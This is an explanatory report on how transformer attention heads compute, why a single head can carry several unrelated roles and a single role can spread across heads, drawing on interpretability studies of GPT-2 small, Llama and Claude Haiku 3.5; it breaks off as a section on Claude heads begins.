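# Attention heads with several roles, and behaviours spread across several heads

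## What does an attention head compute?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in a text to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position on its own. Each attention layer runs several attention heads in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it is small and public, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 per layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms a trained network runs, often treat these heads as the working parts. They look at where a head attends, remove it to see what the model can no longer do, and give it a name such as "name mover head".

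A head may do several unrelated jobs in different texts, or one job may be spread across several heads so that none of them shows it clearly. In either case, an explanation that gives each head one role will be incomplete or wrong, even if the experiments behind it were sound.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word, and predicts the next token. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. From then on, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

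*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing. One layer can write to some of the stream's directions, and a much later layer can read from them. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless another layer writes the negative.

### One head, step by step

The residual stream vector at position $t$, written $x_t$, has length $d_{model}$. A head has four weight matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each shrink a vector from $d_{model}$ numbers to $d_{head}$ numbers (64 in GPT-2 small), and $W_O$ expands it back to $d_{model}$. The head computes its output at position $t$ in four steps.

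1. It computes a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$ for the destination position and a key $k_s = W_K x_s$ for every source position $s$ up to and including $t$. The score of each source is the dot product $q_t \cdot k_s$, which implementations usually divide by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$.
2. A softmax turns the scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The weights $A(t,s)$ sum to one for each destination, and together they form the head's attention pattern.
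3. It computes a value $v_s = W_V x_s$ for each source and takes the weighted sum $r_t = \sum_{s \le t} A(t,s)\, v_s$.
4. It multiplies by the output matrix and adds $W_O r_t$ to the residual stream at position $t$.

Summing over all heads $h$ gives the output of the whole layer:

$$\text{attn}(x)_t = \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h(t,s)\, W_{OV}^h\, x_s, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$$

The scores collapse in the same way, into $x_t^\top W_{QK}^h x_s$ with $W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h$. Textbook descriptions usually stack the results of all heads and multiply by one large output matrix. As Elhage and colleagues show, cutting that matrix into one block per head yields exactly the sum above, so the additive picture involves no approximation. (It leaves out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer.)

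The combined matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends. If two destination tokens place the same weight on the same source token, they receive the same vector from it, regardless of why they attend to it. If an experimenter records the attention patterns and holds them fixed, everything else the heads do is linear.

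Both combined matrices are large but of low rank. In GPT-2 small, $W_{OV}$ is a 768 by 768 matrix, but it first reduces every vector to the 64 numbers of $W_V x_s$. Its outputs therefore span at most 64 dimensions, so its rank is at most $d_{head}$. The same limit applies to $W_{QK}$, because queries and keys also have only $d_{head}$ entries. In Llama-3.1-8B the limit is 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, which is a small fraction but still much more than a head would need for many of the tasks it might do. Elhage and colleagues remark that a head is unwieldy for a task such as checking nearby verbs for tense, which requires moving very little information.

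Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so the equation doesn't require any one head's output to make sense on its own, as long as the sum is useful. Each head's limited rank and separate softmax distinguish it from the others, and the softmax especially matters for whether heads are natural units at all.

### A head with a named role

The best-known type of attention head is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat".

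The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at the first "sat" then encodes, in different directions, that this token is "sat" and that the token before it was "cat". In the later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the second "cat", and its keys from the "token before" information. The query best matches the key at "sat", so the OV circuit copies the identity of "sat" from that position and raises its logit. When the text contains no match, the attention weights must still sum to one, so the head attends to the first token of the text and copies almost nothing from it.

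*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to plausible next words. Real heads meet the two criteria imperfectly, and Olsson and colleagues report a continuum of scores with a clear group at the top.

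This is a good model of a role because it sets a condition on where the head attends and describes what the head then writes. But a head can pass the random-token test and still do something unrelated on ordinary prose, which the test doesn't include. Olsson and colleagues found heads that copy random sequences and also complete looser patterns, including word-by-word translation. These are arguably one job under a broader description, but the random-token test could not have settled that question.

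### Features, superposition and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space (the space of the network's intermediate vectors). For example, word embeddings have a direction for grammatical number. This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working versions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing firmly to any.

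Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. The networks kept only the most important features, one per dimension, when many were active at once, but fit in extra features when they were rarely active by using directions that were not all perpendicular.

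Suppose five features point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If one is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, even though the neighbouring features are inactive. This false reading is called interference, and a threshold can filter it out. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active at strength 1, the inactive feature between them gives the strongest reading, 0.62, while the two active ones read only 0.19. Packing features this way therefore works only if they seldom occur together.

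A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second, simpler network that takes in a model's activation vector $x$ and tries to reproduce it by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b'$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises both the error in $\hat{x}$ and the amount of activity in $f$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a candidate feature direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. L0 is the average number of nonzero entries in $f$; at equal accuracy, a lower L0 means a sparser description.

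A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat the model as a graph whose nodes include attention heads. They note that these nodes are coarser than the features used as nodes in earlier work on circuits. To test a proposed circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still does the task.

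Ablation means removing a part or overwriting its output. The simplest version sets the output to zero. However, later parts may rely on the output's average value as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results of zeroing noisy. They instead substituted the part's average output over a set of reference sentences. Resample ablation substitutes the part's output from a different input. In a typical experiment, Crosbie and Shutova ablated a small share of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B (*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*). Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near chance.

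### Two ways in which "one head, one role" can fail

An attention head is polysemantic if it performs several unrelated jobs depending on context. Successor heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but He, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that the same heads also help form acronyms and do plain copying. For a head to be monosemantic, a single description must fit its behaviour on all the text the model handles, which is a much stronger condition than fitting it on one task. Most heads that researchers have examined closely seem to have more than one role.

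Conversely, one role can be spread across many heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed that models might store "attentional features" in superposition over heads, much as they store ordinary features over neurons. An attentional feature is a hypothetical single-purpose unit of attention, with one condition for attending and one kind of information to move. He et al. call it an attention unit. In their statement of the attention superposition hypothesis, each unit is spread over several heads, and each head contains pieces of several units. Attention superposition therefore implies polysemantic heads, but a head can also be polysemantic without it, if each of its jobs belongs to that head alone.

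Superposition in the residual stream is a separate issue from heads having several roles, since it could occur even in a model where every head had exactly one role. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, observes that the vectors a head attends to may hold features in superposition, which makes it hard to tell what the head is moving.

Some behaviours in real models depend on several heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a learned feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which", and three heads in one layer each account for more than a tenth of its variation. Finding several contributing heads does not establish superposition, because several other arrangements also involve more than one head.

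### Redundancy, composition and division of labour

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small contains all three arrangements that people confuse with attention superposition. It has 26 heads in seven classes, and it predicts who receives something. For example, if a sentence first names Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary".

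Heads are redundant when any one of them would suffice alone. In this circuit, Name Mover Heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because Backup Name Mover Heads, which don't normally do this copying, took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers. Heads in superposition, by contrast, each supply a share of the behaviour that the others do not. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that compensation occurs across model sizes and families but is usually incomplete. A moderate drop after an ablation could therefore result from either incomplete compensation by a backup head or the loss of one share among several, so redundancy and superposition can be hard to tell apart in practice.

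In composition, heads in different layers do different steps in sequence, and the later head reads what the earlier one wrote. An induction head is an example, since its keys depend on the output of a previous-token head. In the name task, S-Inhibition Heads write into the queries of the Name Mover Heads and steer their attention away from the repeated name. An earlier head can also feed a later head's values. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and output map $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Both heads are needed for the behaviour, but each one's step can still be described separately. Attention superposition doesn't require heads to work in sequence, and it can occur among heads in a single layer, which never read one another's output.

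Division of labour means that heads do different, interpretable parts of one task, either in sequence or side by side. In the name circuit, one class of heads detects that "John" has occurred twice, and another copies the remaining name. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes two ways that neurons can represent a green square. The first resembles division of labour among heads. The network uses one neuron for "green" and another for "square", so each neuron has its own meaning. (Olah calls this "composition", a term this report uses only for heads in sequence.) The second resembles attention superposition. The network gives every coloured shape an arbitrary code over four neurons, just as four bits can encode sixteen numbers, and no single neuron means anything by itself.

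The line between these last two is not always sharp, and Anthropic's own example turned out to be a borderline case. The May 2023 proposal rested on toy models that learned rules of the form "if token 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) described how two heads can implement many such rules. One head attends to the current token and always promotes the matching prediction. The other attends to token 0 if it is present and writes nothing; if token 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output. Together they implement a conditional in which each head's part is clear, and Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. In the models that training produced, however, the roles were less neatly separated, and each head handled a subset of the rules.

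## How can one head do several unrelated jobs?

A successor head that also helps to form acronyms uses the same QK and OV matrices for both tasks, and these matrices don't change from text to text. But different texts can use different directions in the matrices, and a matrix of rank 64 can act on 64 independent directions in its input.

### A matrix as a sum of rules

Like any matrix, $W_{QK}$ can be written as a sum of simpler ones, each built from two directions, and the head's scores split up accordingly:

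$$W_{QK} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, a_i b_i^\top, \qquad \text{score}(t,s) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(a_i \cdot x_t)(b_i \cdot x_s)$$

The direction $a_i$ represents a feature of the destination token (a query feature), $b_i$ a feature of the source token (a key feature), and $\alpha_i$ sets how much the pair counts. Because each term is a product, a pair adds to the score only when both of its features are present. An induction head has a pair for every word it can match. For *cat*, the query feature is "this token is *cat*" and the key feature is "the token before this one is *cat*".

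The OV matrix splits up in the same way:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_j \beta_j\, w_j p_j^\top, \qquad W_{OV}\,x_s = \sum_j \beta_j\,(p_j \cdot x_s)\,w_j$$

The head reads the source token along $p_j$ and writes the result along $w_j$. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses this description for the heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, where $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the head maps $p_j$ to $w_j$.

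*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that breaks down real heads in this way. It computes both sums for any two tokens, using a learned dictionary of ten million features. In one poem, a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The top term in the QK sum pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The top term in the OV sum reads a feature for "this token is a line break" and writes one for "predict a line break".

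The two sums share only the source token, since what a head writes from a token doesn't depend on why it attended to that token. So a head can write different things for different attending conditions only if the tokens it attends to differ in the features that $W_{OV}$ reads.

### Four kinds of head

A head can have one attending condition or many, and it can move one kind of information or several.

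| | One kind of information | Several kinds |
|---|---|---|
| **One condition** | Attends to the previous token and copies its identity | Attends to a person's name and writes gender and number along separate directions |
| **Many conditions** | Attends after a repeated word or after a rhyme, and copies what it finds | Joins split years, joins split words and helps to measure line width |

Previous-token heads come closest to the simplest case. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each head's attention scores in GPT-2 small into 64 perpendicular terms, and found that head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11), a previous-token head, relies mainly on one of them. Its output side is bigger because copying the identity of any token takes many read and write directions, but they all do the same thing.

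One head might move several kinds of information by writing them in different directions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) gave GPT-2 short, unfinished sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which should continue with "he". One write direction of head 9.7 promotes "he" and "his", and another promotes "they" and "their". The first has an average activation of +0.115 when the right answer is "he" and −0.453 when it is "she". These measurements cover only what the head writes, so it is an assumption that the head attends under the same condition for both directions.

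Ahmad and colleagues found such directions in several heads and also tested whether they control the prediction. They replaced each gender direction's activation with its average for the opposite gender. This flipped 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". They got near-complete reversals both ways only after multiplying the effect of the directions by five or more. The directions therefore influence the pronoun, but don't fully determine it at their natural strength.

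The poetry head belongs in the lower left of the table. It attends to the token after a repeated word, as any induction head does, and also to the token after a rhyming one. These count as one job because a single rule, "find the earlier match and copy what came next", covers both, and later layers receive the same sort of content whichever feature pair fired. Counting each feature pair as a separate job would give even an ordinary induction head tens of thousands of jobs, one for each word in the vocabulary.

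A description can be made so broad that it fits anything. "Attends to something relevant and copies it", for example, is true of a great many heads. One safeguard is to check whether $W_K$ maps features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream to nearby points in the head's key space, as Luger and colleagues found in a head that helps to select answers to multiple-choice questions. If it does, the head's own weights group those features together. Another safeguard is to test whether the description predicts the head's behaviour on text that wasn't used to write it.

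Only the lower right of the table is almost certainly polysemantic. Joining "1" to "776" and measuring the width of a line share neither a condition for attending nor an output.

### Two jobs in one softmax

Suppose a head has two unrelated feature pairs, and each adds 4 to the attention score when it matches. The context has ten tokens. Token A has the first pair's key feature and one unit of content that the OV matrix writes along direction $w_1$. Token B has the second pair's key feature and one unit of content that the OV matrix writes along $w_2$, which is perpendicular to $w_1$. The other eight tokens score 0 and contain nothing that the head reads.

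If the destination token has only the first query feature, A scores 4 and the other nine tokens score 0. The softmax gives A a weight of $e^4/(e^4+9)$, which is 54.6/63.6, or 0.86. If the destination has both query features, A and B each get 54.6/117.2, or 0.47.

| Query features at the destination | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output along $w_1$ | Output along $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
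| Second only | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A later layer that reads along $w_1$ can detect whether the first job is active, and the second job barely disturbs that reading while idle. When both are active, each output drops by almost half because the attention weights must sum to one. With two separate heads, each output would have been 0.86. Sharing a head therefore does little harm if the two jobs rarely come up at the same token. Packing features into too few dimensions does little harm under the same condition.

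The jobs don't always compete. If a single token carried both key features, its score would be 8 and its weight would be 0.997, so the head would output both contents at nearly full strength.

If the first pair adds 8 instead of 4 and the destination has both query features, token A gets a weight of 0.98 and B gets 0.02. If a token with a score of 0 replaces A, B gets 0.86. The head now implements "attend to A if present, otherwise B", although its weights contain no explicit condition. B's own score is 4 in both texts, and its weight changes only because the score it competes with drops from 8 to 0.

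Luger and colleagues point out that heads could use the softmax for this kind of priority, but they don't know how often it happens. Their attributions can't show it because each one explains a single pair of tokens. Familiar examples include an induction head that attends to the first token when it finds no match, and the toy head from Anthropic's July 2023 update that attends to token 0 if it can and to the current token if not. The induction head's fallback hardly counts as a second job because it writes almost nothing, but a fallback that writes something useful would count.

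### Why a head differs from a neuron

Researchers usually connect polysemantic neurons with superposition, but Luger and colleagues argue that this connection doesn't extend to attention heads.

An MLP neuron produces one number, and the layer multiplies that number by a fixed direction and adds the result to the residual stream. If a neuron reaches an activation of 1 both for French text and for lists of chemicals, it adds the same vector in both cases. Later layers can distinguish the two cases only if other neurons supply the difference, and then the meaning lies in a combination of neurons, which is superposition by definition.

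A head in GPT-2 small can write in up to 64 dimensions. In the worked example, the head wrote one job's output along $w_1$ and the other's along $w_2$, so a later layer could distinguish them using this head's output alone. Such a head is polysemantic, but none of its jobs depends on another head.

A real head could be polysemantic with or without superposition, and Luger and colleagues haven't determined which applies to their line width head. The difference matters because researchers can analyse a head without superposition just by splitting it into parts, but if there is superposition they have to analyse the head together with its neighbours.

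They suggest testing this directly by finding weights for several new heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output. In the worked example, the matrices split perfectly because each job has its own terms in both sums, but the softmax doesn't split. Where the original head gives A and B 0.47 each, two replacement heads would give them 0.86 each, so the copy would be wrong in exactly the cases where the jobs compete. An exact copy would need the pieces to share one softmax. Luger and colleagues allow that an attentional feature might need a somewhat different nonlinearity from an ordinary head.

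### More pairs than dimensions

A head can cleanly separate at most $d_{head}$ feature pairs by keeping them perpendicular, and the same limit applies to its write directions. Beyond that limit, some pairs must overlap.

Overlap can still be workable. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, gives a construction in which each of $m$ items should attend to exactly one other item. Every item gets a random signature, a list of $d_{head}$ entries that are each +1 or −1. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of its target. A correct pair agrees in every entry and scores $d_{head}$. In a wrong pair, the agreements and disagreements mostly cancel, so the score is around $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ in size. With 64 dimensions, a correct pair scores 64 and a wrong one typically scores roughly 8 or −8, so a threshold of 32 separates nearly all of them.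 The dimension needs to grow only with the logarithm of $m$, so one head can hold far more relations than it has dimensions.

Adler's construction starts from inputs in which each item has its own dimension. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than items, so items share dimensions and interfere with each other. Adler shows that this interference grows with the number of relations assigned to each head.

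Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained a single head to find the right item among 16 by matching two hidden variables, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ independent components respectively. When $r_1 + r_2$ was at most $d_{head}$, each component of the query interacted almost only with its counterpart in the key. When the sum exceeded $d_{head}$, components of the two variables interacted with each other. The head still did well in most settings. Lee and colleagues suspect that the softmax makes this possible, because the right item only has to outscore the others.

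*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses a similar toy model, a head of dimension 5 trained on up to ten feature pairs of varying importance. Each of the important pairs had its own direction, but the least important all shared the weakest one. The head couldn't tell these pairs apart, and could match the query feature of one with the key feature of another.

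Adler's signatures spread the overlap evenly, while training in this toy model pushed it onto the least valuable pairs. The goals also differ, since Adler requires every relation to work and the toy model weights some more than others. A language model probably values its jobs unequally too. If real heads behave like the toy one, a head's main job could look clean while its rare jobs are tangled together, and a study of its strongest behaviour would miss the tangle. (This crowding happens inside one head, so it isn't attention superposition.)

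### Singular vectors inside real heads

To look for separate jobs in a trained head, researchers have to choose a set of directions, because there are endless ways to write the same matrix as a sum. The most common choice is the singular value decomposition (SVD):

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_k$. Each singular value $\sigma_k$ measures the strength of its term. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 terms.

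Franco and Crovella measured how many of these terms a head uses at a time. They ran the name task on GPT-2 small and looked at cases where a head put more than half its attention weight on one token. In each case they treated the largest group of terms that summed to zero or less as noise and counted the rest. The count was usually 20 or fewer and often two or three. Head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition Heads, used about the same six terms across prompts. Ordinary text from the web gave similarly small counts.

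Head 3.0 is an exception. It attends to earlier copies of the same token and uses a broad set of terms. Franco and Crovella explain that a head has to compare two tokens along many dimensions to check whether they are identical. So a single job can occupy most of a head, and the number of active terms doesn't measure the number of jobs.

Ahmad and colleagues went further and interpreted individual terms. They assigned a number between 0 and 1 to every singular direction in GPT-2 small, then trained these numbers to switch off as many directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. On the name task, the pruned model kept about 9% of the directions and matched the full model's prediction 77% of the time. On a task about comparing years, it kept about 5% but matched only 33% of the time, so it approximates the original poorly on that task.

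They then examined head 9.6, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a Name Mover Head. Three of its QK terms looked interpretable:

- Term 1 gives a very high score to the first token of the text and little to anything else. Its learned number was 0.53.
- Term 7 separates names and objects (average score +3.52) from actions such as "went" and "gave" (−4.44). Its number was 0.64.
- Term 28 favours names, especially at their first mention: "Kevin" scores 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. Its number was 0.97.

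The measurements support the claim that the head has several sub-functions, which is weaker than Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that it carries out several independent computations. Terms 7 and 28 both help the head attend to names, and since the score is a sum, they work together on one job. Term 1 looks like the usual default of attending to the first token. Showing that the head is polysemantic would require evidence that it behaves in unrelated ways in other kinds of text.

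The labels are also imprecise. The word "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85 on term 28, more than the second mention of "Kevin", so "name detector" isn't quite accurate. In head 9.1, on the task about years, the SVD divides what looks like one function among several perpendicular terms. They all pick out the last two digits of the starting year, and two of them rank that token highest in nearly every prompt.

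### Are these the model's own divisions?

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as subroutines, and Franco and colleagues tried to provide one. In their toy model, tokens are sums of features, and a head learns to attend when one particular feature is in the query token and another is in the key token. After the features and the head were trained together, the head's top singular vectors pointed almost exactly along those two features. When the model had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs to attend to, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

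They also prove what happens when the features stay fixed and the head looks for one pair, $x_1$ in the query and $y_1$ in the key. After ideal training,

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} x_1, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1,$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are matrices that record how the query features and the key features are spread over the space. If they are spread evenly in all directions, the inverse matrices only rescale, and the singular vectors match the features exactly.

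If not, they can differ a lot. Take a plane with just two query features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2$ at 45 degrees to it. Then

$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1}x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vector lies 45 degrees from the feature and exactly perpendicular to $x_2$. This makes sense because the head needs a direction that responds to $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. But it means a singular vector shows what the head tests for, which may differ from how the model represents the feature.

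Several pairs raise a further problem, because singular vectors are perpendicular by construction and can match several features only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. Training made the features nearly perpendicular in the toy model, but only one head used them. In a language model, hundreds of heads use the same features, and it isn't obvious that training could make the features nearly perpendicular for each head.

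Even perpendicular features don't guarantee the right answer. The head in the worked example has two pairs of equal strength, and if their directions are perpendicular unit vectors, then

$$a_1 b_1^\top + a_2 b_2^\top = a_+ b_+^\top + a_- b_-^\top, \qquad a_\pm = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(a_1 \pm a_2), \quad b_\pm = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(b_1 \pm b_2).$$

Both sides are valid singular value decompositions of the same matrix. The left side lists the two jobs, while each term on the right is half of one job and half of the other. The weights give no reason to prefer the left side. Exact ties won't occur in practice, but when two singular values are close, a small change in the weights can turn one description into something like the other. In the runs with 20 pairs, Franco and colleagues gave every pair a different target strength, so this problem didn't arise.

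The evidence from real models is indirect because nobody knows their true features. Franco and colleagues tested whether only a few terms account for each attention decision, as they should if singular vectors match features. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four terms were typically enough for the heads involved in the name task, and this sparsity developed during training. It disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random, so low rank alone doesn't explain it. The SVD is therefore much better than an arbitrary choice of directions, but this doesn't show that each term is a feature. Franco and Crovella had expected features to correspond to small groups of singular vectors more often than to single ones, which would let a head recognise more features than it has dimensions.

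Lee and colleagues start from a condition that a person has chosen, rather than from the head's own singular vectors. They average the products of query and key entries over token pairs that meet the condition, then subtract the average over pairs that don't. If everything else is held equal, the difference isolates the part of the query-key space used for that condition.

Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that say which object is in which box ("the jam is in box Z") and then ask where one of them is. Heads that attend to the right box used two conditions. One matches the object's position in the list and takes up two or three dimensions, while the other matches the object itself and takes up nine or ten. Swapping the components for either condition between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions did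 almost nothing. As in head 9.6, both conditions serve a single job.

This method has a drawback, because someone has to name the condition first and the model may divide things differently. In the toy model, when there was enough room, the head broke each of the two hidden variables into smaller independent parts, although the experimenters had defined each variable as one feature.

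## How many heads in language models do more than one job?

A head's weights can support several jobs, but researchers can't tell from the weights alone whether the head learned more than one during training. To find out, they have to observe how the head behaves on ordinary text, but most studies have observed heads on one task at a time.

### Two early cases

In 2023, researchers studying how a four-layer transformer without MLP layers completes the documentation of a Python function found that one of its heads, 1.4, behaved like an induction head in one part of the prompt and like a previous-token head in another. They then collected the head's attention patterns on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, about five million in total, with one for each destination token. A program labelled a pattern whenever one simple behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it.

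The most common label was attending to the last few tokens. But the program left many patterns unlabelled, including about 87% of those that started from either of two indented line breaks. Reading the examples showed that the head also often attended from an indented line break to an earlier one with a deeper indent.

To test whether the model relied on all three behaviours, the researchers wrote a set of code prompts for each one and forced the head to attend only to the first token of the text at the position that mattered for the prediction. The share of prompts on which the model's top prediction was right fell from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation, and from 100% to 80% for previous-token prompts. The same intervention at other positions changed little. This suggests that the model relied on all three behaviours, though the researchers couldn't say how the head's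 weights produced them.

Successor heads are a second example of heads that do more than one job. Gould, Ong and colleagues described them in *Successor Heads* (2023) as heads that map a token to the next one in a natural order, such as numbers, months or days. These heads also contribute to acronyms and copying, and they favour numbers greater than an earlier one.

### Every head in GPT-2 small

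Isolated cases don't show how many heads do more than one job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tried to find out for GPT-2 small by inspecting all 144 of its heads.

They trained one SAE per layer. Each of the layer's 12 heads computes a weighted sum of values, a vector of 64 numbers, and then multiplies it by its output matrix. The SAE takes the 12 vectors from before this multiplication, concatenated into one vector of 768 numbers, and learns to reconstruct that vector from a dictionary of 24,576 features (twice as many in layers 5 and 7). Training on the whole layer lets the SAE find features that draw on several heads, but it doesn't assign each feature to a head.

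To attach one, they cut each feature's direction $d_i$ back into 12 pieces, one per head, and compared the lengths of the pieces. The score of head $k$ for feature $i$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If a feature draws equally on all 12 heads, each head's score is 1/12, or 0.08. If one head's piece is 15 times as long as each of the others, its score is 15/26, or 0.58.

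Krzyzanowski took the ten highest-scoring features for every head. He read the texts that activated each feature most, looked at which source tokens contributed and which next tokens the feature promoted, and judged whether the ten features belonged together.

| Judgement on a head's top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
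| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| Anything more mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The survey's best-known result is that over 90% of the heads have several roles. This figure combines the last three rows, which hold 130 heads. It would fall to 85% if the heads in the second row were counted as having a single role.

The survey didn't count uninterpretable heads, though people sometimes misquote its result as "90% of heads are uninterpretable". A head with several roles can have a clear description for each of them. Two of the researchers did rate the interpretability of 30 randomly chosen features per layer. They found a clear explanation for about 80% on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4.

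Kissane and colleagues regard their figure for polysemantic heads as a lower bound. One unrelated feature among the ten examined is enough to rule out a single role, but a head whose ten features are all related could still have a second role that appears further down the list. If a layer's 24,576 features were split evenly, each head would have about 2,000, so ten is roughly half a percent of them.

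But the bound holds only if the annotator read the features correctly. Suppose every head had just one role, but the annotator mistook one feature in twenty for something unrelated. Then about 40% of the heads would fail the test, nearly all because of one or two odd features. Only eight heads in the survey have so few odd features, so such errors probably didn't inflate the total much.

A bigger problem is deciding how broadly to draw the groups. All of head 5.10's top ten features respond to the general context of a text and promote words that suit it. Krzyzanowski marked the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues concede that one could also call it a general "context" head. Head 9.0, by contrast, appears as a candidate for a single role, although its features cover the passing of time, where someone's focus should be and things done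 to eyes. It's hard to think of a rule that would give head 9.0 a single role and head 5.10 several.

Kissane and colleagues used a test without SAEs to confirm that head 10.2 is polysemantic. Its top features suggested that it copies digits ("Image 2/8" and later "Image 5/8") and also predicts the random-looking strings at the end of shortened web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both sets, removing 10.2 raised the loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) more than removing any other head in the layer. This is good evidence that 10.2 does two jobs, but nobody has run such a test on the other 129 polysemantic heads.

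The survey also found a difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5, the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. It hadn't been clear why the model would need both. The top features of 5.1 mostly responded when at least two tokens in a row had matched earlier text, while one matching token was enough for 5.5.

On random repeated sequences, when only one token matched, head 5.5 already put about 0.7 of its attention on the token that induction predicts. Head 5.1 put less than 0.3 there, but over 0.7 when the match was longer. Kissane and colleagues then took real passages with long matches and replaced a token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token dropped from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. The two heads respond to different lengths of match, so neither is a spare copy of the other. The usual test for induction heads doesn't reveal this,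 because it repeats a long random sequence and both heads pass.

### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues examined far fewer heads than the survey did, but in more depth and in a much larger model. They chose heads that looked instructive, so their cases can't be used to estimate the percentage of heads that do more than one job.

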